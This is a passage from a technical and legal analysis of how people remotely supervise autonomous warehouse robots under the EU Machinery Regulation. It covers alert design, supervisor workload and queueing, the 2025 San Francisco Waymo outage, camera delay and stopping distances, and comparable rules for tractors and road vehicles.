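|---|---|---|
| On | Watching the screen | Yes |
| On | Doing other work, but able to receive and answer alerts | Yes |
| On | Absent, and nobody else receives the alerts | Unclear; a cautious design treats the function as inactive |
| Off | Anywhere | No |

De Koning supports this reading in substance, since she describes the supervisor's task as "event-based intervention". But she also allows the supervisor to sit in the machine's cabin, whereas the Regulation defines the function as remote. CEMA hoped the Commission's application guide would prevent diverging interpretations, but the guide doesn't cover autonomous machines yet.

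The third row of the table matters most on a night shift. Section 3.2.4 does not expressly require a person to be on duty, but an alert that nobody receives cannot "alert the supervisor". A cautious design would have the supervisor log in at the start of the shift and answer a test alert. If a real alert went unanswered for a minute, it would go to a second person. After another minute without an answer, the robots would drive to their refuges, and the system would treat the function as inactive only once they had arrived. If it did so earlier, the ban would leave the robots wherever they were.

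A button that the supervisor has to press every few minutes shows little more than that somebody is at the desk, because people can learn to press it without looking at the screen.

### Why continuous watching fails

Even a person paid to watch the screen for a whole shift would be a poor safeguard. Laboratory experiments since the 1940s have found that people watching for rare signals miss more of them as time passes, often within the first half hour. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement.

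Supervising a robot becomes more monotonous as the robot becomes more reliable. If a robot needs help at random times, on average once every ten hours, its supervisor has a 45% chance of never having to help during an eight-hour shift.

Watching a whole fleet is less dull but leaves more gaps in supervision. A supervisor who looks at each of 40 robots for three seconds needs two minutes to check them all. The example robot can travel 180 m in that time. If a dangerous situation lasts five seconds, the supervisor has about a 7% chance of looking at the right robot at any point during it.

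#### Rebuilding the picture

A supervisor who returns to the screen after other work also has to find out what is happening. Researchers call this knowledge situation awareness. Christensen and colleagues, who tested the cautious ship manoeuvre, use its common division into perception, comprehension and projection. In a warehouse, the supervisor might first perceive that robot 12 is standing still. They then have to comprehend that it is waiting for a lift that has lost power, and project that the next two robots will queue behind it and block a forklift route.

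A supervisor who has followed events may already understand the situation, but one who was on the telephone has to work it out from the beginning. Christensen and colleagues cite a survey on conventional merchant ships suggesting that responding and regaining situation awareness can take minutes, including the walk to the controls. A supervisor already at a desk should be faster, but understanding the problem can still take much longer than pressing a button.

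#### Too many alarms

Alerts free the supervisor from watching the robots, but they can create so much work that the supervisor stops reading them properly. The 600 needless alarms a day in the earlier example of a 40-robot fleet amount to one every 2.4 minutes. If each took a minute to handle, they would take ten hours of work a day, not counting time spent on real faults.

False alarms waste time and also make people trust the system less. In their work on remote operation centres for electric ferries, Man and Persson list trust in automation, situation awareness and workload among the core concepts of earlier research.

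#### What section 1.1.6 adds

Section 1.1.6 of Annex III requires manufacturers to reduce operators' fatigue and stress as far as possible. One principle they must take into account is "avoiding monitoring that requires lengthy concentration". The term "operators" plausibly includes a supervisor who starts, stops and moves robots.

This is a principle of good design, not an absolute ban on monitoring. Still, it makes it very hard to justify a gap in a robot's detection by saying that somebody will watch the camera images all day. Under the same section, manufacturers should also avoid a machine-determined work rate. An alert system breaks this principle if new alerts arrive as fast as the supervisor can close the old ones.

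Under section 1.6.4, the design must also limit the need for operators to intervene. Improving the robot so that it needs help less often should therefore come before hiring more supervisors. De Koning adds that researchers should study how to protect supervisors' well-being, since engineers will probably keep depending on them when machines fail.

### The three-vessel experiment

The most useful controlled study of one person supervising several machines comes from shipping. Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024), in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, tested 32 people in a simulator. According to Veitch's dataset (2023), they were expert navigators and video-game players who remotely supervised autonomous ferries. The experiment varied five factors:

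- The participant was a navigator or a gamer.
- They monitored passively for 5 or 30 minutes.
- They supervised one vessel or three.
- They had 20 or 60 seconds to deal with the critical event.
- They did or did not have a decision support system.

Every participant went through two events. In the first, the automation detected the problem and handed over control. In the second, the participant had to detect the problem and take over.

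People performed worse when they supervised three vessels, when they had only 20 seconds, and when they had no decision support. Neither navigators nor gamers performed better overall. The length of the monitoring period affected people's boredom but had only minor effects on their performance.

That last result is only weak evidence against the laboratory findings on vigilance, which it seems to contradict, because thirty minutes is a small part of a shift and the sample was small. Five factors with two settings each give 32 combinations, so there was presumably one participant for each, and every main comparison was between two groups of 16. A simple comparison of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a large difference, of about one standard deviation, and less chance of detecting a smaller one.

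Some findings also changed between versions. In the 2023 preprint by Veitch, Alsos and Cheng, longer monitoring affected performance in combination with time pressure, and gamers had an advantage in some conditions. The number of vessels, the available time and decision support had effects in both versions, which makes these effects more credible.

Most AMRs, unlike a drifting ferry, can stand still while the supervisor thinks, so a 20-second limit should rarely apply to an AMR with a sound fallback. The effect of supervising three vessels is more worrying, because warehouse fleets are much larger. Christensen and colleagues report that remote centres mostly still assign one operator to each vessel. They know of no published demonstration that one person can reliably supervise several vessels under realistic conditions.

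There has been little testing with larger numbers of vessels. In a student thesis from Leiden, *Enhancing operator situational awareness through enhanced design of Shore Control Centre interface*, 13 participants monitored one, three or six vessels. Groups this small, typically four or five people, can help improve an interface but can't establish how many vessels are too many.

### What a good alert contains

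Because people can't watch continuously, the alert has to show them what they missed. The example below is for a robot that has stopped after touching something.

| Content | Example |
|---|---|
| Which robot, and where | Robot 17, in front of fire exit 3 |
| What happened, with evidence | Contact on the left bumper 20 seconds ago; picture from the left camera |
| Present state | Stopped, brakes on, deck locked |
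| What happens without an answer | The robot stays where it is |
| Urgency | High, because the exit is blocked |
| Possible responses | Send someone to check; remote movement is locked until then |

A message such as "Error 4012" contains none of this, so the supervisor would have to look up the code, find the robot on the map and open its camera. The evidence also lets the supervisor question the software's interpretation. In the Cruise collision, the software mistakenly identified a side impact, but the side-camera picture showed the pedestrian's legs. An alert that reported only a side impact would have repeated the software's mistake.

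The supervisor can judge how much time they have from the entry on what happens if they don't answer. If the robot will stay still in a harmless place, they can finish a phone call first.

Section 3.3 requires each remote control unit to identify clearly the machine it controls. A screen that serves 40 robots can easily fail to do this. If the list puts the newest alert at the top, and one arrives just as the supervisor clicks "start", the command may go to a different robot. The display should hold the selected robot in place until the supervisor has finished, and show the robot's name and position beside the buttons.

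Alerts with the same cause should appear together. If an access point fails and 12 robots stop, one message that names the access point and lists the robots is much more useful than 12 messages about lost connections. The list must also show which robots are blocking exits.

Under section 1.7.1.2, warning devices must be unambiguous and easy to perceive, and the operator must be able to check at any time that they work. If alerts go to the supervisor's phone, this check should include the phone.

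#### What an alert cannot do

Performance in the ferry study was worse at 20 seconds, which is a good reason not to design a robot that needs a quick answer. De Koning proposes sorting machines into five levels of controllability, based on how well the machine perceives a hazard and how well it can respond, compared with human reaction times.

Her two criteria are also useful for judging when alerts help. If a robot detects a person and can brake, it should stop first and send any alert afterwards. If it detects a problem it can't solve, such as being in front of an exit, the alert is essential. If it doesn't detect the hazard, it won't send an alert, so better alert design makes no difference. De Koning acknowledges that whether her method is effective is still an open question.

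### How many robots one person can serve

Let U be the average time a robot works before it needs help, and I the average time the supervisor spends on each intervention. After helping one robot, the supervisor has U minutes before that robot needs help again. In that time they can help U/I other robots. Adding the first robot gives the total:

N = U/I + 1

If robots work for nine minutes and each intervention takes one minute, one person can serve ten robots.

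The result is very sensitive to I, which must include the time to read the alert, understand the situation, give the order and check that it worked. If understanding the situation takes an extra minute, I doubles and the supervisor can serve only five robots. The formula also treats I as constant, although the ferry study suggests that people perform worse with more machines. If each additional robot made every intervention three seconds longer, the limit would fall from ten robots to seven.

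#### Why the average misleads

The formula assumes that robots ask for help one at a time, at regular intervals. In practice, two may ask within seconds, and then none for ten minutes. The next table keeps the averages of nine minutes and one minute but uses a standard queueing model in which both times vary randomly, following exponential distributions.

| Robots | Supervisor busy | Average wait for help to begin | Share of time a robot is working |
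|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 48% | 31 seconds | 86% |
| 7 | 64% | 58 seconds | 82% |
| 10 | 83% | 2 minutes | 75% |
| 20 | Over 99% | 10 minutes | 45% |

With ten robots, the formula predicts no waiting. In the random model, each robot waits an average of two minutes for one minute of help, even though the supervisor is idle 17% of the time. A supervisor who has other duties or takes breaks can handle fewer robots. A company might accept ten robots on economic grounds if it is content with each working 75% of the time, but an average wait of two minutes may be too long for a robot stopped in a fire exit.

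#### When every robot calls at once

The random model still assumes that the robots' problems are independent, but a network failure or a sudden change in lighting can affect the whole fleet. If 40 robots call for help at once and the supervisor needs one minute for each, the last robot waits 39 minutes and the average wait is 19.5 minutes.

More reliable robots can make this worse, because the formula allows more of them per supervisor. If a robot needs help for two minutes every five hours, the formula allows 151 robots. After a fault that affects all of them, the last robot would wait 150 × 2 minutes, or five hours, for help. Rearranging the formula gives (N − 1) × I = U, so the last robot in a fleet of the maximum size always waits as long as a robot normally works between interventions.

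To plan for such an event, a site can replace U with the longest acceptable wait. If no robot may wait more than four minutes and each intervention takes one minute, a supervisor can serve 4/1 + 1 = 5 robots that request help at the same time. A fleet of 40 would then need eight supervisors.

Few companies would keep eight people on duty for a rare event. They can do more by having robots stop at refuges and keep out of doorways, so that the wait is harmless. Dealing first with robots that block exits also helps. If three of the 40 robots are blocking exits and the supervisor starts with them, the third waits two minutes. If they were last in the queue, the exits would stay blocked for more than half an hour.

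A button that stops the whole fleet is useful in this situation, but one that restarts it is much harder to justify, because the supervisor would need to see every robot's surroundings.

### The San Francisco power failure of December 2025

A well-documented example of simultaneous calls involves road vehicles, to which the Machinery Regulation doesn't apply. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that a power failure cut electricity to nearly a third of San Francisco on 20 December 2025. Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that the failure affected 130,000 customers at one point, and that videos showed Waymo's driverless taxis standing in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

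Waymo's taxis treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns to cross. Sometimes a car also sends a request for a "confirmation check" before it goes. Waymo employs fleet response agents to answer these requests (Insurance Journal, *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025).

Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, but the outage caused a spike in requests, according to a company statement quoted by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. The resulting backlog delayed some answers and added to the congestion. Waymo attributes the city-wide gridlock mainly to the scale of the outage and the number of disabled signals. That is plausible, since dark signals also slow human drivers, but the company has an obvious interest in this explanation.

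As the blackout continued, Waymo directed its cars to pull over and park so that it could return them to their depots in waves, according to Smart Cities Dive (2025). Waymo told Fortune (2025) that most active trips ended before the cars pulled over or went back to a depot.

Philip Koopman, who also analysed the Cruise collision, told Fortune that this appeared to be an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. It is cautious for a car to stop and send a request to a person when its software is uncertain, but if hundreds of cars do this at the same time, the people answering can receive more requests than they can handle, even if every car works as designed.

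Stanford CIS points out that some taxis were blocking others, so clearing the jam could require moving particular cars first. The queueing calculations leave this out. It may also be difficult for a remote assistance system that treats each car separately. In a warehouse aisle, a supervisor who answers calls in order of arrival might release the fourth robot in a line and find that it can't move until the first three have gone.

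#### Asking less often

Waymo announced a software update to let its cars cross dark junctions "more decisively", along with better emergency procedures and more training for first responders. Fewer confirmation requests would shorten the queue, but whether the change is safe depends on how well the cars decide without confirmation. The figure of 7,000 crossings doesn't settle this, because it doesn't separate crossings the cars made alone from those an agent confirmed.

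It also doesn't give the number of requests. If, for example, one crossing in 20 had led to a request, the agents would have received 350. At one minute each, that is almost six hours of work. A large team could handle this easily if the requests were spread over a day, but only with difficulty if most came within the same half hour.

Missy Cummings of George Mason University told Insurance Journal that the outage highlights the need to regulate how robotaxi companies use remote assistance. Section 3.2.4 already regulates remote assistance for autonomous mobile machinery in the EU, but it sets no limit on response times, so it would not have prevented a similar backlog.

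A power failure in a warehouse could have much the same effect. The lights go out, so the camera models' confidence drops on every robot at once, while the lifts stop and the access points restart. If the design requires a supervisor to confirm each restart, all 40 robots will join the queue.

Restarting in waves would help here too. With two supervisors who each need one minute per robot, the fleet software could offer two robots a minute for release, starting with those that block exits or other robots. The rest could stay parked until their turn, and the whole fleet would be running again in about 20 minutes. A site can rehearse this during a quiet hour by having every robot request help at once and recording how long the last one waits.

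## Direct view, camera view and when remote observation is adequate

Before a supervisor releases a stopped robot, somebody has to judge whether anyone is too close to it. Section 3.2.4 of Annex III to the European Union's Machinery Regulation allows a supervisor at a desk to make that judgement from a screen. The supervisory function may accept orders only when the protective devices work and the supervisor can "see directly or indirectly" the robot's movement and working area.

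### What the supervisor has to see

The section does not specify a resolution, viewing angle or maximum delay, or how much of the area the supervisor must see. An AMR may be free to travel through a hall of 10,000 m², and few sites have cameras covering every square metre. A sensible interpretation is that the supervisor must see whatever matters for the order. This includes at least the space around the robot and, for a move to a refuge, also the path and the destination.

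The manufacturer has to build this condition into the equipment. Software can check that a recent picture is on the screen before enabling the start button, but it can't easily check that the supervisor is looking at it. Direct view is even harder to verify, because there is no picture to check. One solution is a control that works only from a place with a direct view, such as a key switch beside a window overlooking the aisle.

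A map display probably doesn't meet the condition by itself. It shows the robot's calculated position and the obstacles its sensors have detected, so a person the sensors missed does not appear on it. The wording of Section 3.2.4 supports this interpretation, because it uses "see" for the condition on orders and deals separately with the information the robot has to send. A map can supply much of that information.

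A person who steers the robot is probably its driver, so section 3.2.1 requires the manufacturer to provide enough visibility for safe driving, with cameras or other devices where direct vision is inadequate. Section 3.3.2 also requires an easy way for the driver to check, before moving off, that parts such as raised forks are positioned for safe movement.

### When the picture is lost

Read literally, the visibility condition also applies to stopping. If a robot's camera failed while it was driving down an aisle, and a colleague phoned the supervisor to say that somebody had fallen there, the supervisor would be unable to stop the robot despite knowing it was dangerous.

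Three interpretations avoid this result. One applies the condition only to starting and moving, in line with the rule that nothing may impede manual stopping. This also fits the purpose of the condition, which is to protect people from movements ordered without a view, because stopping the robot without one rarely endangers anybody.

Another option is to keep a stop control outside the supervisory function. Section 3.2.4 limits what that function may do, but doesn't mention other controls. A separate wireless stop button on the supervisor's desk, with its own safety-rated link, would then remain usable without a picture. Similarly, Section 3.3.3 requires a remote-controlled machine to stop when it receives a stop signal, without requiring that the operator can see it. However, an inspector may regard a button beside the supervisor's screen as part of the supervisory function.

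Under the third interpretation, the supervisory function is inactive once the picture is lost, so the robot has to stop by itself and nobody needs the remote stop. The rule that an active function must give the supervisor a complete and accurate view partly supports this reading. But an immediate stop raises the same problem as it does after a lost radio link, because a dirty lens could leave a robot stopped in a fire exit.

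A cautious design can satisfy the purpose of the section without settling the argument. It keeps the stop available at all times and blocks start and move orders whenever the picture is missing, frozen or too old. If the picture fails during a movement the supervisor ordered, the robot stops by itself. Whether it may continue an ordinary delivery without a picture depends on its onboard protection and on how long the picture is missing. After a stop without a picture, somebody has to walk to the robot, because the supervisor can't move it again from the desk without a view.

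### Four ways of observing a robot

| | Direct view | Fixed camera | Onboard camera | Map display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | One aisle or an open area | The area below and in front of it | Wherever the robot goes, in the lens's direction | The whole site |
| Blind spots | Behind the robot, loads and racks | Behind racks and tall loads | Close to the chassis and under the load | Anything the sensors have missed |
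| Depth | Good nearby | Poor along the line of sight | Poor with a single lens | To scale, if the position estimate is right |
| Detail | Fades with distance | Fades with distance | Good nearby | Symbols only |
| Lighting | Eyes adapt to a wide range | Glare and darkness hide people | The same, and it changes as the robot moves | No effect on the display |
| Delay | None | Video processing and network | The same, plus the radio link | Age of the last report |
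| Sound | Yes, unless there is glass in between | Only with a microphone | Only with a microphone | Alarms only |
| Context | People, traffic and smells such as smoke | Traffic approaching from several sides | Mostly what is in front of the lens | Routes, exits and other robots |

A camera shows less detail at a distance than its resolution suggests. A fixed camera with a 90° lens and a picture 1,920 pixels wide covers a width of 10 m at a distance of 5 m, so a hand 10 cm wide takes up 19 pixels. At 20 m, the picture covers 40 m and the hand takes up about five pixels. The supervisor would notice a standing person at that distance, but would have little chance of recognising a hand beside a wheel.

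Depth is hard to judge for a similar reason. If the same camera is mounted 4 m above the floor and the robot is 20 m away, the line of sight slopes down at only 11°. A one-metre gap along the aisle then appears about a fifth as large as the same gap across it. A person standing well behind the robot can seem to be touching it, or a person can seem clear of it when they are not. A second camera at right angles to the first resolves most of these cases.

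An onboard camera is nearer, but it can't see the floor right in front of it. If the lens is 0.4 m above the floor and points straight ahead, with a vertical viewing angle of 60°, the nearest visible floor is 0.69 m away. An arm lying closer than that is outside the picture. Tilting the lens downwards shrinks this blind area but shortens the view ahead.

A sudden loss of light affects both kinds of camera at once, while a laser scanner supplies its own light and keeps measuring. The robot may then still work while the supervisor sees only a black screen. Infrared lamps on the robot help if the camera is sensitive to infrared light.

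#### Why direct view also fails

Watching a robot directly from the same hall is usually best when the person is near it, but distance is one of its limits. A person with normal eyesight can just separate details about one sixtieth of a degree apart, which is 2.3 cm at 80 m. At that distance, they can't tell whether the robot is touching somebody or standing 2 cm away. They also can't read a robot number 3 cm high from beyond about 20 m, so they may send an order to the wrong machine.

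The robot itself blocks part of the view. If an observer whose eyes are 1.6 m above the floor stands 10 m from a robot carrying a load 1.2 m high, the load can completely hide a person crouching at a height of 0.9 m up to 7.5 m behind it. A load taller than the observer's eye level hides anyone up to that height directly behind it, at any distance. Racks can hide whole aisles, so somebody at the end of one aisle cannot see into the next.

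Watching several robots divides an observer's attention, whether the observer is in the hall or at a screen. An observer in a glass-walled office above the hall has fewer blind spots but cannot hear a shout for help.

The Regulation treats direct and indirect view equally, which is reasonable given these limits. A worker who can walk around the robot has the best view, but a supervisor looking down a long aisle may well have a worse view than a colleague with two good cameras.

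### What experiments show about delay and picture quality

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses*, tested remote steering of a mobile robot, the closest match to an AMR. Ten volunteers with an average age of 23 drove a simulated robot along a set route with a joystick, as quickly and accurately as they could. The researchers delayed the joystick commands by 0 to 500 ms, in steps of 100 ms.

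The volunteers drove more slowly and strayed further from the path as the delay grew. Leaving aside stable differences between individuals, delay accounted for 67% of the variation in speed and 81% of the variation in path deviation. The increase from 200 to 300 ms was the first to make a statistically significant difference to either measure. Brain activity changed at a shorter delay, between 100 and 200 ms, in a pattern that the researchers associate with a higher mental workload.

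Chen and colleagues suggest 400 ms as the maximum allowable delay because their measures seemed to level off there. This conclusion is much weaker than the rest. Performance had already deteriorated by 300 ms, and it can level off at an unacceptable level. The levelling off is also uncertain because only ten people took part. The confidence interval for the change in speed between 400 and 500 ms includes zero, but also most of the range estimated for the change between 200 and 300 ms. The paper doesn't mention randomising the order of the delays, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results.

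Delay in the video has a similar effect on automatic steering. *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026) reports 180 simulated runs in which a lane-keeping program steered from delayed images. The program kept to its lane reliably when the one-way delay was below 150 ms. Control became unstable somewhere between 150 and 225 ms, and the share of completed runs fell sharply beyond that range. Adding a delay to the commands made control fail sooner, even when the video delay stayed the same.

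No person took part in those runs, so the thresholds don't carry over directly to human operators. People can slow down when control gets difficult, as the ten volunteers did, which may explain why their performance declined more gradually. The simulation also had constant delays and no lost packets. Real radio links vary from moment to moment, and an operator can't get used to a changing delay.

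*Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026) divides the total delay into the time taken to send the command, process it, move the robot and return the picture. Where several parts of a robot move in parallel, the slowest one sets the movement delay. Speeding up one stage helps little if another is much slower. For example, if the video delay is 0.4 s and the combined command and response delay is 0.1 s, even an instantaneous command link would leave at least 80% of the total delay.

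The same work measured how long operators in a simulation took to reach targets of 2, 4 and 8 cm under different delays. Delay mattered most in fine tasks. Operators who can't judge the robot's present position overshoot, wait for the picture to catch up and then correct in the opposite direction. Delay would affect an AMR more when docking with a conveyor than when clearing a wide aisle.

#### A sharp picture can be an old one

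Delay had little effect on ratings of picture quality in *Remote Teleoperation of Endovascular Robots* (2026), a study of surgical robots. Participants guided an instrument through blood vessels over an emulated network and rated the video on a five-point scale. The median rating stayed close to 4 at every setting for delay and variation in delay. It fell to 2 or 1 when data packets were lost, and from 4 to 1 when network capacity was cut from 40 to 30 Mbit/s.

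For 14 of 16 participants, confidence was more closely related to picture quality than to perceived delay. Yet picture quality and low perceived delay had similar correlations with making fewer errors. Among the clinicians, low perceived delay correlated more strongly with finishing quickly than picture quality did, with mean correlations of 0.37 and 0.18.

These correlations come from a small group doing a very different job, but they suggest that robot supervisors may trust a sharp picture even when it is outdated. The screen should therefore show the picture's age and cover the picture with a warning once it is too old. The steep fall between 40 and 30 Mbit/s also shows that a modest loss of capacity can ruin the video. Stop commands need far less capacity, so the robot may still receive them after the video has become useless.

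#### Frame rate, field of view and camera position

Participants in these experiments steered, reached for targets or followed a route. None of the experiments tested whether people notice a hazard on a screen. Geometry gives some minimum requirements for hazard detection, but it can't show how often a supervisor would overlook a person in plain view.

A camera that sends five images a second can miss an event for up to 0.2 s, in addition to the transmission delay. The example robot and a person walking towards it approach each other at 3.1 m/s, so they come 0.62 m closer in that time. At one image a second, they can come 3.1 m closer between images. Older research on low frame rates often gives about 15 images a second as a practical minimum for steering. A lower frame rate may be enough for inspecting a stationary robot.

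A person can stay outside a camera's narrow field of view until the robot collides with them. Suppose somebody walks at 1.6 m/s along a side aisle and reaches the crossing at the same moment as the example robot. Throughout the approach, the person stays at about 47° to the robot's direction of travel. An onboard camera with a 90° lens covers 45° to each side, so the person never enters the picture. A 120° lens would show them throughout, unless a rack blocked the view, but with the same number of pixels it would give 42% fewer pixels per metre in the centre of the picture.

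A camera raised on a mast shows more of the floor beyond a low obstacle, but a tall load behind the camera blocks the rear view, and the deck may hide the floor next to the chassis. The manufacturer should test the final arrangement with loads of every permitted size, because a load may block a view that is clear when the deck is empty.

### Stopping a robot by camera

Even if a supervisor is already watching the right camera view with a finger on the stop button, the delay before braking is still 1.5 s: 0.4 s for the video to arrive, 1.0 s for the supervisor to react, and 0.1 s for the command and the robot's response. At 1.5 m/s, the example robot travels 2.25 m during this delay and another 0.75 m while braking, 3.0 m in total.

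The whole process takes 2.5 s. A person walking towards the robot at 1.6 m/s covers 4.0 m in that time, so the two must be at least 7.0 m apart when the camera records them.

| How the stop begins | Time before braking | Robot's stopping distance | With a person walking towards it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot's own scanner | 0.1 s | 0.90 m | 2.66 m |
| Someone with a direct view and a stop button in hand | 1.1 s | 2.40 m | 5.76 m |
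| Supervisor with 0.4 s video delay | 1.5 s | 3.00 m | 7.00 m |
| Supervisor with 1.0 s video delay | 2.1 s | 3.90 m | 8.86 m |
| Supervisor with 0.4 s video delay who reacts in 2.0 s | 2.5 s | 4.50 m | 10.10 m |
| Supervisor with 0.4 s video delay, robot at 0.3 m/s | 1.5 s | 0.48 m | 3.20 m |

By the time the screen shows a gap of 7.0 m, the real gap has already shrunk to 5.76 m. When the supervisor presses the button, it is 2.66 m, exactly the distance that a stop triggered by the scanner needs. In this case, the supervisor's order therefore adds nothing to what a working scanner would achieve by itself.

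If the person first comes into view less than 4.65 m away, the robot and the person meet before the robot begins to brake, unless the scanner or the person prevents it. People often step out from behind a rack closer than this. Better equipment can shorten the delay only partly, because the supervisor's reaction is the longest part of it. Even someone standing in the aisle with a stop button needs 5.76 m.

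Driving more slowly doesn't solve the problem either, because a walking person covers 2.4 m in the 1.5 s before braking begins, whatever the robot's speed. The robot would have to slow to 0.1 m/s to bring the required distance down to the scanner's 2.66 m.

These figures are also optimistic. A supervisor who has been watching an uneventful camera feed for half an hour may not notice the person at all. If the network loses the stop command and the robot brakes only after a link timeout of 0.5 s, the required distance grows by up to another 1.24 m.

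According to the calculation, a supervisor can stop the robot before it reaches a hazard that is stationary, visible from far away and invisible to the scanner. If the supervisor sees an oil patch 10 m ahead of the robot, there are more than four seconds to spare, because the stop takes 3.0 m. The same reasoning applies to smoke, a leaning load or a raised floor hatch. But the supervisor can't be used to protect people whom the robot can't detect. The calculation rules this out, as does the legal requirement that the robot's control system perform its own safety functions.

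### What each task requires

The view a person needs depends on the task. A camera picture that is too slow for preventing a collision may be adequate for finding out which robot is blocking a door. The following conditions come from the example robot and the legal text, and no standard sets them in this form.

#### Noticing a fault

Delay matters little once a robot has stopped. A five-second-old picture still shows that the robot is standing in a fire exit, so one still image every few seconds would be enough. The supervisor needs evidence that doesn't depend on the robot's own position estimate more than they need speed. If the robot has miscalculated its position, the map may show it in an empty bay when it is in the doorway, while a fixed camera above the exit shows where it is.

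A camera feed that nobody is watching doesn't count as a way to detect anything. The site therefore needs a way to draw attention to the exit camera, such as software that raises an alert when any object stays in the doorway for more than 30 seconds. This check works even when the robot's position estimate is wrong, because it doesn't use that estimate.

#### Ordering a stop

A supervisor needs no view to order a precautionary stop and should be free to order one on the basis of a telephone call alone. If somebody relies on the stop to prevent harm, however, the supervisor must be watching, and a stationary hazard must be visible for at least two seconds before the robot reaches it. With less warning, even the alert supervisor in the example stops the robot too late.

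If a site can't guarantee those two seconds, it should slow the robot there or keep it away from the hazard. A raised floor hatch just beyond a corner is a typical case. The site can mark the area as off-limits on the robot's map while the hatch is open, which protects people better than a camera would.

#### Authorising a restart

The robot stands still before a restart, so coverage and detail matter more than video delay. The supervisor has to see the floor on every side of the robot, the load and, if possible, the space under the chassis. The images must be taken after the robot has stopped. They should also show something that changes, such as a running clock added at the camera, so that the supervisor can recognize a frozen image.

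The longer a supervisor inspects a camera image, the older the image is when the robot starts moving. If the supervisor decides in one second, 1.5 s pass between the recorded image and the start of the movement, and somebody can walk 2.4 m towards the robot in that time. If the supervisor studies several views for five seconds without looking back at the earlier ones, somebody can walk 8.8 m. The supervisor should still take the time to look for things that don't change quickly, such as a trapped foot or a shifted load, and the scanner should block the start if anybody has walked up in the meantime.

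This division of work fails where neither covers the danger, such as a hand under the chassis. After a contact or an unexplained stop, an ordinary set of cameras is therefore not adequate, and someone on site has to look.

#### Repositioning

Throughout a move to a refuge, the supervisor also has to see the path, the destination and anybody who might get in the robot's way. The control station can enforce this by sending permission messages only while a fresh picture is on the screen. At 0.3 m/s with a timeout of 0.5 s, the robot would travel at most 18 cm after the last valid message before stopping.

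If the robot finds its own way, a video delay of 0.4 s is tolerable at that speed, since the robot is only 12 cm further on than the picture shows. Delay matters more when the supervisor steers. In the example, video, command and response take 0.5 s in total, not counting the supervisor's reaction time. This is longer than the delays at which Chen and colleagues first measured a significant loss of performance. The comparison is rough because they delayed only the commands, but it is a good reason to prefer a "go to refuge" order over a joystick.

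Slow steering by camera might still work in an open area. At 0.3 m/s, the supervisor can stop the robot within 0.48 m of where it was when the camera recorded a stationary obstacle. The onboard camera in the earlier example cannot show the floor closer than 0.69 m, which leaves a margin of 0.21 m if the lens is at the robot's front edge. In a doorway or beside a rack, a technician with a hand control has a much better view and no video delay.

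### Rules for tractors, delivery robots and road vehicles

Other fields have rules for how well a person must see a machine that moves without a driver on board. These rules don't apply to warehouse AMRs, but they show alternatives to the short formula in section 3.2.4.

#### California's driverless tractors

California's workplace safety rules for farms link the view to distance and speed. Under the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Operation of Agricultural Equipment*, self-propelled equipment that is moving under its own power must have an operator stationed at the controls. An exception covers equipment that furrows in the soil guide along its course. Its operator may be off the machine if all of these conditions hold:

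- They have a good view of its course and of any employees in the immediate vicinity.
- The brake and throttle controls, and any steering controls, are within easy reach of their station.
- They are no more than 10 feet (3 m) from the controls and don't have to climb over anything to use them.
- The machine travels at no more than 2 mph (0.9 m/s).

A camera in a distant office can't satisfy this exception, however good its picture, because under the rule a view is useful only if the person can act on it quickly. A machine moving at 2 mph would stop in about 1.25 m, assuming the example robot's brakes, a one-second reaction and 0.1 s for the machine to respond. A tractor brakes differently, but low speed and short reach together give the operator a realistic chance to prevent an accident.

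The latest amendment in the department's published history, which took effect in July 2020, concerned lighting and did not change the operator requirement. However, Agri-Pulse's *Cal/OSHA's plan for driverless tractors meets stiff pushback* reports that the state's safety agency issued a memo allowing driverless tractors if no workers are in the zone of danger. This condition largely confines them to empty fields, an arrangement closer to the enclosed zone for AMRs than to remote observation.

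Agency staff have since proposed four options. The state could allow only light, slow machines near people, require a safety driver or nearby observer during testing, approve each machine before it goes into commercial use, or take no new action. The chair of the standards board said no decision would come soon.

Farm groups object that the restriction applies only in agriculture, although similar machines already work without a rider in parks and along roadsides. Worker advocates want better data and clear safeguards before the restriction is eased. According to Agri-Pulse, the advisory committee found almost no hard data on injuries involving autonomous tractors, mainly because accident reports don't distinguish them from conventional ones.

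#### Automated road vehicles in the EU

The EU's rules for fully automated road vehicles allow observation from anywhere, but restrict what the observer may do. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines a "remote intervention operator", who may confirm a manoeuvre that the stationary vehicle proposes or ask the vehicle to begin a fallback stop. After such a stop, the operator may ask it to move to a better place nearby at no more than 6 km/h. The operator may never drive the vehicle, because its automated system must keep control throughout, including obstacle detection.

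This is close to the "go to refuge" order for an AMR, except that section 3.2.4 sets no speed limit. The limit of 6 km/h is about 1.67 m/s, slightly faster than the example robot. With the example's brakes and delays, a remote observer would need 3.4 m to stop a machine at that speed. The limit makes sense only because the vehicle detects obstacles itself.

Kröger and Brettin explain that if a remote operator is part of the manufacturer's safety concept, the vehicle must have vision systems that show its interior and surroundings so that the operator can assess the situation. They give cameras that follow ISO 16505, a standard for camera-monitor systems, as an example. They add that the operator needs reliable live data, a stable and protected radio link, acceptable delay and enough time, but they give no figures for these.

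The vehicle rule concerns the equipment that the vehicle carries. Section 3.2.4 goes further for machinery, because the supervisory function must reject an order when the view is missing. However, the vehicle rule specifically covers the vehicle's surroundings, whereas section 3.2.4 leaves the extent of the "movement and working area" to interpretation.

The supervisor in the Machinery Regulation does work that French rules would largely assign to an operator. According to DGITM's *Remote intervention* (2024), a paper from the French transport ministry, a 2022 decree separates the operator who carries out remote interventions from a supervisor who verifies that the procedures are followed.

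The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), an amendment of March 2026, leaves the definition of the remote operator unchanged but adds rules for automated valet parking, including a test for restarts. The tester places the smallest relevant object around the stationary vehicle, which must detect it and not set off. The object represents the smallest road user that the system can detect, and the manufacturer specifies its size. The vehicle itself therefore has to check the area near its bodywork, and the test doesn't depend on a remote person noticing anything.

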